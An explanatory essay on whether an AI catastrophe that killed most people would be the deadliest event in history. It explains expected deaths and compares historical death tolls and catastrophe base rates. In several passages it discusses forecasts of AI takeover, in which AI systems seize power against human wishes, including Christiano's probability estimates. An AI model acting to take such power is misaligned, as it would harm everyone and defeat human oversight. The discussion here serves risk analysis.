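# Would an AI catastrophe be the deadliest in history, and how are its expected deaths calculated?

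## What does the claim say, and what is an expected death?

An AI catastrophe is an event in which advanced artificial intelligence leads to a very large number of deaths. It could happen if AI systems act against human wishes and nobody manages to stop them, or if people use them to fight wars and build weapons far more destructive than today's. No such event has happened, but some AI researchers and forecasters think one could happen this century, and some of them think it could kill nearly everybody.

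The claim is that an AI catastrophe that killed most people would be the deadliest event in human history. It concerns only how large the event would be if it happened, so a person who puts the chance at one in a million can accept it as readily as a person who puts the chance at one in two. How much anyone should worry today depends on both the chance and the size, and the usual way to combine them is to calculate the expected deaths. People often confuse size and chance in argument. They hear "this would be the worst thing that ever happened" as "this will probably happen", or they dismiss the size of the event because they doubt that it will happen.

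### How many people are "most people"?

The UN Population Division still uses the 2024 edition of *World Population Prospects* as its main set of population figures. StatisticsTimes' *World population* (2026), which reproduces those figures year by year, gives a projected world population of 8,300,678,395 for 1 July 2026. Half of that is about 4.15 billion, slightly more than the world's population in mid-1976, so an event that killed most people would kill more than 4.15 billion.

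Demographers disagree slightly about the total. The US Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) puts the world population at 8.2 billion in July 2026. The bureau thinks the population reached eight billion in 2023, whereas the United Nations' *Our growing population* gives the date as 15 November 2022. The rounded totals differ by about 100 million people, which is more than the population of Germany (83.5 million, according to dpa-AFX's *Die Weltbevölkerung wächst*). This difference doesn't affect the claim, because half of the lower total is still 4.1 billion.

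### Four outcomes that people merge

"AI doom" can refer to any of four outcomes, and billions of deaths separate them.

| Outcome | What has to happen | Deaths at the 2026 population |
|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe | An event kills at least 10% of all people within five years | 830 million or more |
| Death of most people | An event kills more than half of all people | More than 4.15 billion |
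| Extinction | Everyone dies, or too few people survive for the species to continue | About 8.3 billion |
| AI takeover that people survive | AI systems gain effectively all power against human wishes | Possibly none |

The 10% threshold for a global catastrophe comes from a 2022 forecasting tournament, described in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. It is one of several conventions. *Extinction of the human species*, a review article, notes that "global catastrophic risk" has no single crisp definition, so two people who each give a probability of "global catastrophe" may be talking about events of quite different sizes. The tournament's definition also has a five-year window, so it would exclude a disaster that killed a tenth of humanity over thirty years.

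*The extinction tournament*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that the organisers of the same tournament defined extinction as fewer than 5,000 survivors. At today's population, an event would have to kill more than 99.9999% of people to meet this definition. An event that killed nine people in ten would not meet it, because about 830 million people would still be alive, and they might rebuild.

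Three of these outcomes are nested. Any event that causes extinction also kills most people, and any event that kills most people within five years is also a global catastrophe. A consistent forecaster must therefore consider extinction no more likely than most people dying, and most people dying within five years no more likely than a global catastrophe. AI takeover is outside this ordering because it is defined by power rather than deaths. A takeover might kill everyone, a tenth of humanity, or nobody.

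The term "existential catastrophe" covers more than extinction, though it sounds like a synonym. The review article repeats the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2013 definition, which includes both the premature end of intelligent life that began on Earth and lasting, drastic damage to what that life could have become. A collapse from which civilisation never recovers would count, and so would a permanent dystopia in which nobody dies early. Readers therefore can't calculate a death toll from a 30% probability of existential catastrophe unless whoever gave the estimate also says how much of that 30% involves people dying.

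In 2023, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano gave separate probabilities for several outcomes. People often asked him for the probability of a really bad outcome from AI, and he thought the question had several versions with different answers. He put AI takeover at 22%, with 15 percentage points from systems that humans build and 7 from still smarter systems that those systems go on to build. He gave a 20% chance that more than half of all people would die within ten years of someone building AI powerful enough to make human labour obsolete. He gave a 46% chance that humanity would irreversibly spoil its future, in any way, over the same ten years.

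Those figures overlap, so adding them up would count some futures twice. Christiano split his 20% for the death of most people into 11 points for deaths because of a takeover and 9 points for deaths from other causes, such as a more destructive war or terrorism. The 11 points are already included in the 22% for takeover, which means he thought about half of takeovers would leave most people alive. The chance of a takeover, or of most people dying, or of both, is therefore 22 + 9 = 31%. He then added 15 points for other ways of ruining the future, such as unwise commitments that nobody can undo, and reached 46%. Most people are still alive in 26 of those 46 points.

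Two of Christiano's numbers could apply to the claim about the deadliest event in history, depending on what counts as an AI catastrophe, but the 46% plainly does not. If the term means a takeover that kills most people, the probability is 11%. If it also includes wars and terrorist attacks that become far deadlier because AI has sped up technological change, the probability rises towards 20%. When people die soon afterwards from something else, in a world that AI has made faster and more dangerous, Christiano would not call those deaths "from AI", though he doubted that most people would find the difference comforting. Using the broader definition nearly doubles the probability, and people who quote a single figure seldom say which definition they used.

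His list also gives no separate probability for extinction. When a reader asked what he meant by dying, he explained that for causes other than takeover he had treated the death of most people and the death of everyone as about equally likely, and he admitted that this was imprecise. He wrote that his numbers had "0.5 significant figures" and might come out as 50% one day and 33% another. Only the 15% was related to his day job, and he advised readers against deferring even to that. His estimates are one man's guesses from 2023 and weak evidence about how large the risk is. They are much more useful as an example of how to present such estimates, because each outcome on the list has its own number and a reader can see which futures that number covers.

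### What an expected death is

Suppose 1,000 people live in a town below a dam. Engineers judge that the dam has a 1% chance of failing during its working life, and that a failure would kill everyone in the town. The expected deaths are 1% of 1,000, which is 10.

To get the figure in general, one lists the possible outcomes, multiplies the number of deaths in each by its probability, and adds up the results:

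expected deaths = (probability of outcome 1 × deaths in outcome 1) + (probability of outcome 2 × deaths in outcome 2) + …

The outcomes on the list must not overlap, which is why the double counting in the last section matters. If the engineers also thought there was a 5% chance of a partial failure that would drown 40 people, that would add 0.05 × 40 = 2 expected deaths, bringing the town's total to 12. Outcomes in which nobody dies also belong on the list, but they add nothing to the sum.

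In probability theory, "expected" means an average over the possibilities. The word misleads people because in ordinary English it means what somebody thinks will happen. The town's ten expected deaths are an average. If we consider only the complete failure, there is a 1% chance that 1,000 people die and a 99% chance that none do, so exactly ten deaths is not a possible outcome.

If a hundred towns each had a dam like this one, and the dams failed independently, the average result would be one failure and 1,000 deaths, or ten deaths per town. The actual result could be far from that average, since the chance that all hundred dams would hold is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

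Very different dangers can also have the same number of expected deaths. A 1% chance of 1,000 deaths, a 10% chance of 100 deaths and the certainty of ten deaths all come to ten. Someone who hears only the total can't tell which danger it describes, and many people would feel differently about them. Any error in the estimates also carries over into the total. If the engineers overestimated the chance of failure and it was really 0.1%, the correct figure for the town was 1 expected death.

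An expected death is also different from a death in a historical record. When a historian writes that a flood killed ten people, ten particular people died, but a dam with ten expected deaths may never kill anyone. The claim that an AI catastrophe would be the deadliest event in history depends on how many people would die if it happened, so that is the number to compare with the tolls of past wars and plagues. The expected deaths, which are lower unless the catastrophe is certain, are used to judge how much the risk matters before anyone knows whether it will happen.

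### Probability, severity and horizon

For an event like an AI catastrophe the calculation needs a probability, a severity and a horizon. In its simplest form it runs:

expected deaths = probability over the horizon × severity × number of people alive at the time

Probability is the hardest to estimate. Engineers who assess a dam can look up how often similar dams have failed, but no such record exists for AI takeovers. A probability here is therefore a degree of belief, and whoever holds it has to defend it by argument.

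Severity is the share of people alive at the time whom the event kills. A share is more useful than a headcount because the world's population will change. The United Nations projects that it will reach about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s and then fall to about 10.2 billion by 2100. An event that killed half of humanity would kill 4.15 billion people in 2026 and more than 5.1 billion at the projected peak. The UN puts the likelihood of a peak within this century at 80%, and the peak could come any time from the mid-2060s to 2100.

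The horizon is the period that the probability covers, and people often leave it out. A 1% chance that a dam fails this year is a much greater danger than a 1% chance that it fails at some point in the next eighty years. Leaving the period open makes the probability useless. The philosopher Hilary Greaves, in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, considers defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction, and one of her objections is that extinction is inevitable in the long run. With no time limit, the probability of extinction is 100% whatever anyone does about AI, but people want to know whether it might come early.

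About eighty years is a common choice, mainly because so many forecasters are asked to give probabilities up to 2100. That date was 78 years away when the tournament took place in 2022 and is now a little over 74 years away, so the round figure of eighty is slowly becoming less accurate. UN projections also run to 2100, so a population figure is available for every year of the period. Eighty years is roughly a human lifetime as well. The UN puts global life expectancy at birth at 73.3 years in 2024 and expects it to reach 77.4 by 2054, so a probability up to 2100 is close to the risk a child born today would face over their lifetime.

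The choice is still a convention, and not everyone follows it. Christiano's 20% covers the ten years after somebody builds powerful AI. To compare it with probabilities for 2100, a reader would first need to estimate whether and when such AI will arrive this century.

A long horizon also changes who would die. Most people alive in 2026 will have died of other causes by the 2090s, so most victims of an AI catastrophe in that decade would be people born after 2026.

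## How would it compare with the worst catastrophes so far?

An event that killed most of the people alive in 2026 would kill more than 4.15 billion. No recorded war, plague or famine killed more than about 100 million, with the possible exception of plagues that lasted for centuries. But the world used to have far fewer people, with fewer than half a billion alive when plague reached Europe in the 1340s. A fair comparison therefore also needs the share of humanity that each event killed. That share is often harder to establish than the toll, because both the toll and the world population at the time may be guesses.

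Nearly all of these tolls are estimates. Our World in Data's *What were the death tolls from pandemics in history?* (2023) explains that for recent pandemics, researchers usually estimate excess deaths by subtracting the deaths they'd expect in a normal year from the deaths that occurred. For older disasters, they may compare the population before and after, or model how a disease spread. Counts of officially recorded deaths are usually much too low. Estimates differ widely even for COVID-19. Through the end of 2021, the World Health Organization estimated 14.8 million excess deaths and the Institute for Health Metrics and Evaluation estimated 18.2 million.

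The pandemic figures below come mainly from Our World in Data and João Fabiano's review *What was the deadliest natural catastrophe?*, which ranks disasters by the share of humanity they killed. The figures for the wars and China's famine are the ranges that historians and demographers commonly give. The shares of humanity killed in those events and in the Americas are based on an assumed world population of roughly 400 million in the thirteenth century, 500 million in 1500, 2.3 billion in 1940 and 3 billion in 1960.

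| Event | Dates | Deaths | Share of humanity |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Plague Pandemic | 541–750 | 30–50 million (200 million in an extreme case) | 0.6–4.4% of everyone born in the period |
| Mongol conquests | 13th century | 20–60 million | 5–15% |
| Black Death | 1346–1353 | About 50 million in Europe, no agreed world total | 5–15% |
| Depopulation of the Americas | 1492–1600 | About 48 million | About 10% |
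| 1918 influenza | 1918–1920 | 17–100 million | 0.9–5.3% |
| Second World War | 1939–1945 | 50–85 million | 2–4% |
| Famine in China | 1959–1961 | 15–45 million | 0.5–1.5% |
| COVID-19 | 2020 to November 2023 | About 27 million | 0.3% |
| An event that kills most people | 2026 population | More than 4.15 billion | More than 50% |

The eight historical events killed about 665 million people in total over fifteen centuries, if we take the highest toll in every row and double the Black Death's European toll to allow for the rest of the world. An event that killed 10% of people today would kill 830 million.

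The figures for the Mongol conquests are the weakest in the table. They depend heavily on Chinese household counts, which fell steeply between the early and late thirteenth century. Some of the missing people had died, but others had fled or lived in places where officials could no longer count them. The range for the Second World War is wide mainly because historians disagree about deaths from hunger and disease, especially in China. The famine of 1959–1961 has a threefold range because demographers have to estimate how many deaths went unregistered and how many people would have died anyway. Some older famines may have killed a larger share of humanity. The highest figure Fabiano found for the Great European Famine of 1315–1317 comes to 1.9% of humanity, though he took it from Wikipedia and found that Wikipedia's death tolls tend to be too high.

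### Rebuilding the Black Death's toll

A careful estimate of the Black Death's toll can differ greatly from a popular one. Fabiano divided Wikipedia's highest toll by the world population of the time and got 44% of humanity. He thought this nearly impossible, so he made his own estimate, region by region.

Fabiano began with Europe, where the records are best. Historians estimate that the plague killed between a quarter and two thirds of the population. He used a third, which came to 5.5% of the world's people. For the Middle East and North Africa, he took one expert's estimate that a third of the people in Syria and Egypt died and applied it to the whole region, which added 1.5%. Almost no records survive from Asia, where more than half of humanity lived and where most historians think the plague began. He assumed that only China was affected there, at half of Europe's death rate, which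 added 3% and brought the total to 10%.

The same figures provide a check on the 44%. If a third of Europeans made up 5.5% of humanity, then Europe had 16.5% of the world's people, and the Middle East and North Africa had 4.5%. Even if the plague had killed everyone in both regions, the toll would have been only 21% of humanity. If a third died in each, as Fabiano assumed, nearly half of everyone else on Earth would have had to die to bring the total to 44%. That remainder includes the peoples of the Americas and Australia, whom the plague could not have reached.

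Fabiano's 10% is still a rough figure. Nearly a third of it comes from assumed deaths in China, and without them the total is 7%. But his figure for Europe may be too low. Our World in Data puts the European toll at 50–60%, following two recent histories by Ole Benedictow and John Aberth. They argue that earlier historians relied too much on records of the nobility, who ate better and lived in cleaner houses than most people, and so were probably less likely to die. Other researchers put the toll at about 40%. Changing only the European figure, to 60%, would raise Fabiano's world total to about 14%. He also cites a literature review by Luke Muehlhauser, who estimated 5–15%, which is about as precise as the evidence allows.

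The popular figure for the First Plague Pandemic is also inflated, but for a different reason. The pandemic began in 541, under the emperor Justinian, and outbreaks continued for two centuries. Wikipedia's highest toll is 24% of humanity, but only because it divides deaths from a much longer period by the number of people alive at one time. Fabiano instead divided the deaths by the number of people born during the two centuries. As a deliberately extreme case, he assumed that the plague killed a fifth of all the people born in Europe, North Africa and the Middle East. That would be about 200 million deaths among 4.5 billion births worldwide, or 4.4%. He considered this certainly too high, and a toll of 30–50 million gives 1% or less.

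The depopulation of the Americas may have been proportionally as large as the Black Death. Our World in Data gives a population of about 54 million before Columbus arrived in 1492 and 5.6 million in 1600, a fall of about 48 million, or 90%. People died from smallpox, measles and other diseases to which they had no immunity, and from war, conquest and slavery. The 48 million isn't a count of deaths, because it leaves out people who were born and killed in between and includes a shortfall of births. The fall also took more than a century. But it is the clearest recorded case of a whole continental landmass losing most of its people, and it happened after outsiders arrived with better weapons and unfamiliar diseases.

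### How many people did the 1918 influenza kill?

Estimates for the 1918 influenza differ more than fivefold, although many governments were registering deaths at the time. Johnson and Mueller (2002), in *Updating the accounts*, put the toll at about 50 million and thought the true number might be twice that. They argued that official figures missed many victims because doctors misdiagnosed the illness, records were lost, and many deaths were never registered. The familiar range of "50 to 100 million" comes from their article.

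Fabiano preferred an estimate of 17.5 million deaths from the 1918 flu, just under 1% of humanity. He objected that Johnson and Mueller's figures added up to about 50 million and that they gave no justification for their upper limit of 100 million. His lower number came from *Reassessing the Global Mortality Burden of the 1918 Influenza Pandemic* (2018). To avoid the problem of misdiagnosis, Spreeuwenberg, Kroneman and Paget counted deaths from all causes in thirteen countries, most of them in western Europe, and in British India. They compared the death rates in 1918 and 1919 with those in the years just before and after, corrected for war and long-term trends, and averaged the results. Applying the average to the whole world gave them about 15 million deaths in 1918 and 2.5 million in 1919, or 17.4 million before rounding.

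Spreeuwenberg and his co-authors also argued that a toll above 25 million for the 1918 influenza was unrealistic. If 100 million people had died, India would have had a below-average death rate, although historians often describe it as the worst-hit country. The 1918 influenza was also known for killing young adults, but a toll above 25 million would require children and old people to have died at the highest rates. Of the countries in the sample, only India showed this pattern, and they suspected that other causes, such as famine and malaria, explained it. Fabiano added that censuses around the world would have had to miss the fall in population.

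Ó Gráda (2024), in *H1N1 and WW1*, called the low estimate contested and wrote that it rested on "far flimsier data" than Johnson and Mueller's. He reviewed the evidence country by country, and his table adds up to 30–35 million deaths, although his text gives a total of somewhat under 30 million. Our World in Data objects that the low estimate applies death rates from rich countries to poor ones, where influenza was often deadlier.

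That objection overlooks British India, which had about 60% of the people in the sample. But the method averages countries' death rates, so India counts as only one of fourteen, and the result depends heavily on western Europe being typical of the world. Ó Gráda puts deaths in India at 12 million. If the world total was 17.4 million, only 5.4 million people died in all other countries, which had about 1.6 billion inhabitants, giving a death rate of 0.34%. Spreeuwenberg and colleagues found a rate of 0.59% in their thirteen countries outside India, which were mostly richer than the rest of the world. Both figures could be right only if the countries outside the sample, many of them poor, had a lower death rate than western Europe.

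The low total can therefore be right only if India's toll was much lower. One reason to think it was is that India's death rate was already well above normal in the first eight months of 1918, before the deadliest wave arrived, which suggests that something else was also killing people. The monsoon failed that year, and Tumbe (2020), in *Pandemics and Historical Mortality in India*, lists the resulting drought among the three worst on record. But Tumbe also explains that death registration in British India tended to break down during epidemics, so the all-cause totals would be missing some deaths too. Chandra, Kuljanin and Wray (2012), in *Mortality From the Influenza Pandemic of 1918–1919*, used Indian census data instead of death registers and found at most 13.88 million influenza deaths in the districts they studied. This is lower than some earlier estimates but still hard to reconcile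 with a world total of 17.4 million.

The Japanese figures are another reason to distrust death registers. Estimates from Japan's registers range from 257,000 to 481,000 deaths, but Chandra (2013), in *Deaths Associated with Influenza Pandemic of 1918–19, Japan*, used population counts and found a loss of about 2 million. Not all historians have adopted his figure, and Ó Gráda still uses 453,000.

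Overall, the evidence suggests that 17.4 million deaths is too low an estimate and 100 million is much too high. A toll of around 30 million, or 1.6% of humanity, is easier to defend. The choice of estimate makes little difference to the comparison with an AI catastrophe, because even 100 million deaths would have been 5.3% of the people alive in 1918.

### Population bottlenecks in prehistory

The one serious challenge to the claim that an AI catastrophe would be the deadliest event in history is a possible population collapse long before written records. Geneticists have found signs that the human population was once very small, and some researchers think most people alive at the time died. If they are right, an AI catastrophe that killed 60% of humanity might not be the deadliest by share of the population killed.

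The evidence is indirect. Small populations lose genetic variety faster than large ones, so when geneticists find less variety than they would expect, they infer that the population was once small. Fabiano illustrates this with an urn that contains eight red balls and two blue ones. Someone draws a ball, notes its colour, puts it back and repeats this ten times, and the ten colours make up the next generation. The chance that all ten are red, so that blue disappears for good, is 0.8^10, or about 11%. With only five balls in the next generation, it is 0.8^5, or about 33%.

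They estimate the effective population, which counts only the people who contributed genes to later generations. It is usually smaller than the actual population, and the two don't always rise and fall together. Fabiano describes a case from about 10,000 BC, when the effective number of men seems to have fallen by 60–80%. Researchers have suggested that wars between early settlements caused this. But Fabiano notes that mating patterns may have mattered as much as deaths in war, because the winning men fathered children with many women. A man who lived to old age without having children would be missing from the effective population, just like a man who died in battle.

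Some researchers link the best-known bottleneck to Toba, a volcano in what is now Indonesia that erupted about 74,000 years ago. Fabiano gives a fall in population of 40–90%, and a figure of 97% also circulates. He thinks the weight of the evidence supports some kind of bottleneck, though some studies dispute it. The link with Toba is less certain. Fabiano's sources give possible dates from 20,000 to 120,000 years ago, and a 2018 study accepts that a bottleneck very likely happened but argues that its timing doesn't match the eruption.

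Fabiano's final ranking lists the 40–90% as an estimate of the share of the world killed, but the evidence doesn't support that. The studies he cites measure the effective population, and only outside Africa. A small band that leaves a large population and settles somewhere new can also produce a bottleneck in its descendants' genes, even if nobody dies early. Fabiano also says the decline took hundreds of generations.

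A decline that slow need not involve any killing. For a population to fall by 90% over 200 generations, or about 5,000 years, each generation has to be only about 1.1% smaller than the one before. Couples would have an average of about 1.98 surviving children, instead of the two needed to keep the population steady. Everybody could die of old age without anyone noticing a catastrophe. The real decline may have been much less even, with some terrible years, but the genetic evidence can't show that most of the people alive at any one time died in the same event.

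An even more severe bottleneck has been proposed for a much earlier period. <br>

In *Genomic inference of a severe human bottleneck during the Early to Middle Pleistocene transition*, Hu and colleagues (2023) analysed the genomes of 3,154 living people. They concluded that our ancestors numbered only about 1,280 breeding individuals between roughly 930,000 and 813,000 years ago. According to Popular Science's *An 'ancestral bottleneck' took out nearly 99 percent of the human population*, the study put the initial loss at about 98.7%. That implies a loss of about 97,000 breeding individuals from a population of about 98,000. These ancestors lived long before our own species appeared.

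Other researchers soon challenged the result. The case for the crash rests on how well it explains the genomes of people alive today, but Cousins and Durvasula (2025), in *Insufficient Evidence for a Severe Bottleneck in Humans During the Early to Middle Pleistocene Transition*, found that a model with the bottleneck fits the genetic data worse than one without it. The fossils are a problem too. In the Natural History Museum's *Human ancestors may have almost died out after ancient population crash*, the palaeoanthropologist Chris Stringer says that if a change in climate had severe effects worldwide, he would expect a clearer gap in the fossil record everywhere. He and his colleague Nick Ashton, quoted in Popular Archaeology's *Genomic model suggests population decline in human ancestors*, thought that whatever caused the bottleneck either had limited effects on other human lineages or didn't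 affect them for long.

Neither bottleneck is good evidence that a single event ever killed most of humanity. But both show that calling an event the deadliest in human history is safer if "history" means recorded history than if it means the whole existence of our species and its ancestors.

### Unprecedented by which measure?

An event that killed most people alive today would kill more than 4.15 billion, making it the deadliest ever by number of deaths. Disputes about past disasters don't affect this, because the world didn't have that many people until the 1970s. Fabiano accepts that no prehistoric population bottleneck could have killed as many people as the Black Death, because so few people were alive.

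The record number of deaths is also much easier to exceed now that the world's population is larger. An event that killed 1.3% of people today would kill about 108 million, more than the highest estimate for the 1918 influenza or the Second World War. An AI catastrophe that killed 3% would kill about 250 million, but that share would be similar to the Second World War's. Anyone who calls such an event the worst in history should therefore say whether they mean the number or the share of people killed.

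A catastrophe that killed most people would kill a far larger share of humanity than anything in recorded history. The highest estimate for the Black Death that Fabiano mentions is 17%, apart from a figure of 44% that he rejects, and even the looser claims about the Mongol conquests don't go much beyond 20%. The prehistoric bottlenecks are the only events that might compare, and for the reasons above they are weak candidates. The comparison is less clear for smaller catastrophes. An event that killed 10% of humanity today would be about as severe by share as the Black Death or the depopulation of the Americas, but it would kill many times more people.

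Speed is harder to compare because the claim doesn't include a time span for an AI catastrophe. Most victims of the 1918 influenza died within four months in the autumn of that year, according to *Reviewing the History of Pandemic Influenza*. The Black Death took about six years to cross Europe. If an AI catastrophe killed 4.15 billion people over ten years, an average of 415 million would die each year, nearly five times the highest estimate of deaths in the whole of the Second World War. Over eighty years, the same toll would average about 52 million a year, fewer than the roughly 60 million people who die each year now. It would still be a disaster if those deaths came on top of the normal ones, but people living through it might experience it as a long decline.

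The forecasting tournament defined a global catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of humanity within five years, a standard so strict that researchers disagree about whether any recorded event meets it. The Mongol conquests and the depopulation of the Americas took far too long, and the 1918 influenza killed too small a share. Only the Black Death comes close. If it killed 10% of humanity at an even pace over seven years, about 7% died in any five of them. If it killed 15% at the same even pace, the five-year figure is just under 11%, which would qualify. Nobody knows how many people died in Asia, or exactly when, so we may never know whether the Black Death met the definition.

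An AI catastrophe would have precedents for its geographical reach. COVID-19 spread around the world, and the 1918 influenza reached almost everywhere. Ó Gráda lists the few places that seem to have escaped the influenza entirely, including St Helena, the Brazilian island of Marajó and a few small communities in Alaska. But no recorded event has combined worldwide reach with a very high death rate. The Black Death was far deadlier than influenza but never crossed the Atlantic, and the diseases that devastated the Americas did far less harm in Europe, where people had lived with them for centuries.

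The world's population has recovered from every catastrophe so far, although many peoples and cultures have not. In India, the death rate rose enormously in 1918 and then resumed its earlier decline, according to Tumbe's figures. Europe took much longer to recover from the Black Death, and smaller outbreaks of plague continued until about 1690. An AI catastrophe that killed half of humanity would leave about as many people as were alive in 1976, which is more than enough to rebuild a population. Whether they could rebuild would depend on what had killed the others and whether it was still there. After a plague, the survivors still governed themselves and could plant the next harvest, but people who survived an AI takeover might not be free to do either. A catastrophe that killed everyone would make recovery impossible, which no earlier catastrophe has done.

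## What can past catastrophes tell us about the risk?

Past disasters can show how often catastrophes of at least a given size happen. Forecasters count the events that large and divide by the number of years in the record to get a base rate. Many then adjust it for whatever is unusual about the case they are forecasting. This method works best for events that resemble those in the record, so its usefulness here depends on how much an AI catastrophe would differ from past disasters.

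### How often does a catastrophe kill 1% of humanity?

In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, the AI researcher Jacob Steinhardt took death tolls from Wikipedia's lists of wars, famines, epidemics, natural disasters and forced labour, and divided each by the world population when the event began. He found 85 events that killed at least 0.1% of humanity. Seventeen of those killed at least 1% and lasted less than a decade: eight famines, five epidemics and four wars. The time limit excludes the Mongol conquests and the depopulation of the Americas as a whole, but the list includes two sixteenth-century epidemics in Mexico.

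Eleven of the seventeen events began after 1500, a rate of about 0.02 a year, or one every fifty years. Only six began in the seventeen centuries before that, which Steinhardt thinks is mainly because many older disasters left no good records. The count since 1500 is also uncertain. Seven of the eleven events killed between 1.1% and 1.3% of humanity, so a small downward revision could remove several of them. China's famine of 1959–1961 is not on the list, although the higher estimates of its death toll would qualify it.

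To estimate how often larger events happen, Steinhardt fitted a rule in which a catastrophe ten times as severe is ten times as rare. If r is the share of humanity killed, events at least that severe happen 0.0002 ÷ r times a year. The chance of at least one such event in 80 years is 1 − (1 − annual rate)^80, assuming the rate stays constant and each year is independent of the others.

| Share of humanity killed | Rate per year | Chance of at least one in 80 years | Events on the list since 1500 |
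|---|---|---|---|
| 1% or more | 0.02 | 80% | 11 |
| 10% or more | 0.002 | 15% | 0 |
| 100% | 0.0002 | 1.6% | 0 |

No event on Steinhardt's list began after the Second World War. If the true rate is 2% a year, there is a 20% chance of seeing no such events for 80 years, so their absence is only weak evidence that the world has become safer. Steinhardt does think better food production and storage have made famines rarer, and he hopes this will last. He is less confident about wars because he attributes their decline to American dominance, which may be ending.

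### From rates to expected deaths

The same rule gives an average number of deaths per year. Adding up all the severities between 1% and 100% of humanity gives 0.0002 × ln(100), or about 0.09% of humanity a year, which is 7.4 million expected deaths in a world of 8 billion people. Events that kill 1–10% of humanity and those that kill 10–100% each account for half of these deaths, because events ten times as severe are ten times as rare.

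The shares of humanity killed in the eleven events since 1500 add up to about 17%, or 0.03% a year. The rule's average is nearly three times that. Most of the difference comes from events that kill more than 10% of humanity, and none occurred in that period.

By Steinhardt's figures, the deadliest event since 1500 was the Second World War, which killed 3.1% of the world's population. Under his rule, any event that kills at least 1% has about a one-in-three chance of killing more than 3.1%. The chance that none of the eleven such events since 1500 would pass 3.1% is only about 1.4%, so the rule fits the last five centuries badly. It fits the full list better because that includes two older plagues, the Black Death at 27.2% and the Plague of Justinian at 14.9%.

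Both figures are well above Fabiano's estimates for the same plagues. Even if we accept Steinhardt's figures, his list has only two events above 10% in 2,250 years, which gives a 7% chance of another in 80 years. If only the Black Death counts, the chance is 3.5%. The 15% in the table is therefore at the high end of what the record supports.

### Extending the curve to extinction

The 1.6% chance of everyone dying is much harder to defend, because it comes entirely from extending a line beyond the data. The formula also has no upper limit, so it implies that half of the events that kill "100% or more" of humanity would kill at least 200%, which is impossible.

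Some people in the effective altruism movement object that curves of this kind overstate the risk of extinction. The true probability must reach zero for losses above 100%, and they expect it to start falling faster than the curve well before then. Steinhardt himself gives two physical reasons to agree. A new disease seldom wipes out its host species, because it runs out of victims to infect. Fossil evidence also suggests that an average species has about a one-in-a-million chance of dying out each year. Over 80 years that comes to 0.008%, and the curve gives a probability 200 times higher.

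This is a good objection for plagues and wars, but it may not apply to AI. Curves fitted to battle deaths are steeper than Steinhardt's. On a typical one, a war ten times as deadly is about 40 times as rare. Suppose someone thinks there is a 6% chance that AI will kill everyone in the next ten years. If AI catastrophes followed the battle-death curve, the chance of one that killed at least 10% of humanity would be 40 × 6%, or 240%, which is impossible, so either the 6% is far too high or AI catastrophes don't follow that curve.

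People who accept the 6% figure usually choose the second answer. They expect a superintelligent AI to kill everybody or nobody, with little in between, and a smooth curve can't describe that kind of danger. Historical data can't settle the disagreement, which is about how such an AI would behave.

### Heavy tails

Even within the record, averages are unstable because death tolls have a heavy tail, meaning that a few enormous events account for much of the harm. Steinhardt's seventeen events killed an average of 4% of humanity each, but the Black Death alone accounts for 40% of the total. Changing its toll from 27.2% to 10% of humanity lowers the average to 3%. The average therefore depends on whether the sample happens to include such an event.

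Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, studied 72 epidemics since 429 BC that each killed more than 1,000 people. The median toll was 76,000 and the average was 4.9 million. Their estimate of how quickly epidemics become rarer with size implies that an epidemic ten times as deadly is only about four times as rare. Epidemics in each tenfold size range therefore add more to the average than those in the range below. If tolls had no upper limit, the average would be infinite, and no sample's average could estimate it.

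Death tolls have a limit, because no disease can kill more people than there are. To account for this, Cirillo and Taleb rescaled the tolls so that small ones hardly change and a toll equal to the world's population becomes infinite. With their limit of 7.7 billion, 100 million deaths become about 101 million, and 7 billion become about 18 billion. They fitted a curve to the rescaled tolls and converted the result back to actual deaths. For epidemics that killed more than 200,000 people, this gave an average toll of 20.1 million, compared with 13.9 million in the raw data. The raw average was too low because the sample didn't include the very largest epidemics that the curve allows.

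Cirillo and Taleb had found the same pattern in wars. In *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2015), they analysed 565 conflicts from the last two thousand years and estimated that the true average death toll was at least 1.5 times higher than the sample average. They also found no trend in the number of large wars over the past 500 years, and argued that the peace since 1945 doesn't show that war is in decline.

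Their result for epidemics is less certain than it may appear. *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020), a reanalysis of the same 72 epidemics, found that distributions with thinner tails could explain the data equally well. Cirillo and Taleb's own margin of error also includes distributions with a finite average, even without a limit on deaths. Nobody can tell from 72 epidemics which distribution is right, and the distributions differ most for the largest events, for which there is no data.

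### Expected deaths from pandemics

Researchers can still calculate expected deaths for rare disasters if they understand how those disasters happen. Madhav, Oppenheim and colleagues (2023) did this in *Estimated Future Mortality from Pathogens of Epidemic and Pandemic Potential*, written for the Center for Global Development, a think tank. They supplemented the historical record with millions of simulated outbreaks. For each one, a computer model randomly chose characteristics such as how contagious the disease was, then tracked its spread through the world's population, accounting for travel and countermeasures such as vaccines.

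They used these outbreaks to simulate next year 100,000 times. Influenza and new coronaviruses killed an average of about 2.5 million people per simulated year, but in nine out of ten of those years, no outbreak began that killed more than about 1,400 people. Only 1.4% of the simulated outbreaks killed more than 50 million people, but those outbreaks caused 68% of the deaths. In the model, the chance of a pandemic that kills at least 100 million people is 0.6% each year, or 14% over 25 years.

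For events that kill about 1% of humanity, simulation and the historical record roughly agree. The simulation by Madhav and colleagues gives a 0.8% chance per year of a respiratory pandemic that kills more than 80 million people. Three of Steinhardt's eleven events since 1500 were epidemics, a rate of about 0.6% a year. The two methods differ more for larger events. In the simulation, a pandemic that kills 220 million people is one-fifth as likely as one that kills 110 million, whereas under Steinhardt's rule it would be half as likely. This gives some support to the view that simple curves overstate the likelihood of the worst cases.

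The simulation also has weaknesses when it comes to the most extreme pandemics. Madhav and colleagues warn that an enormous pandemic might provoke a response strong enough to contain it, or might cause society to collapse, killing far more people than they estimate. They left out bioterrorism, laboratory accidents and unknown diseases, and call their total a lower bound. They declined to give a margin of error for the 2.5 million because it would suggest false precision. Much of the model is proprietary, so outsiders can't fully check it.

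Despite these problems, epidemiologists can at least compare a model's output with real outbreaks, which nobody can do for an AI takeover.

### Does any past class of events include AI?

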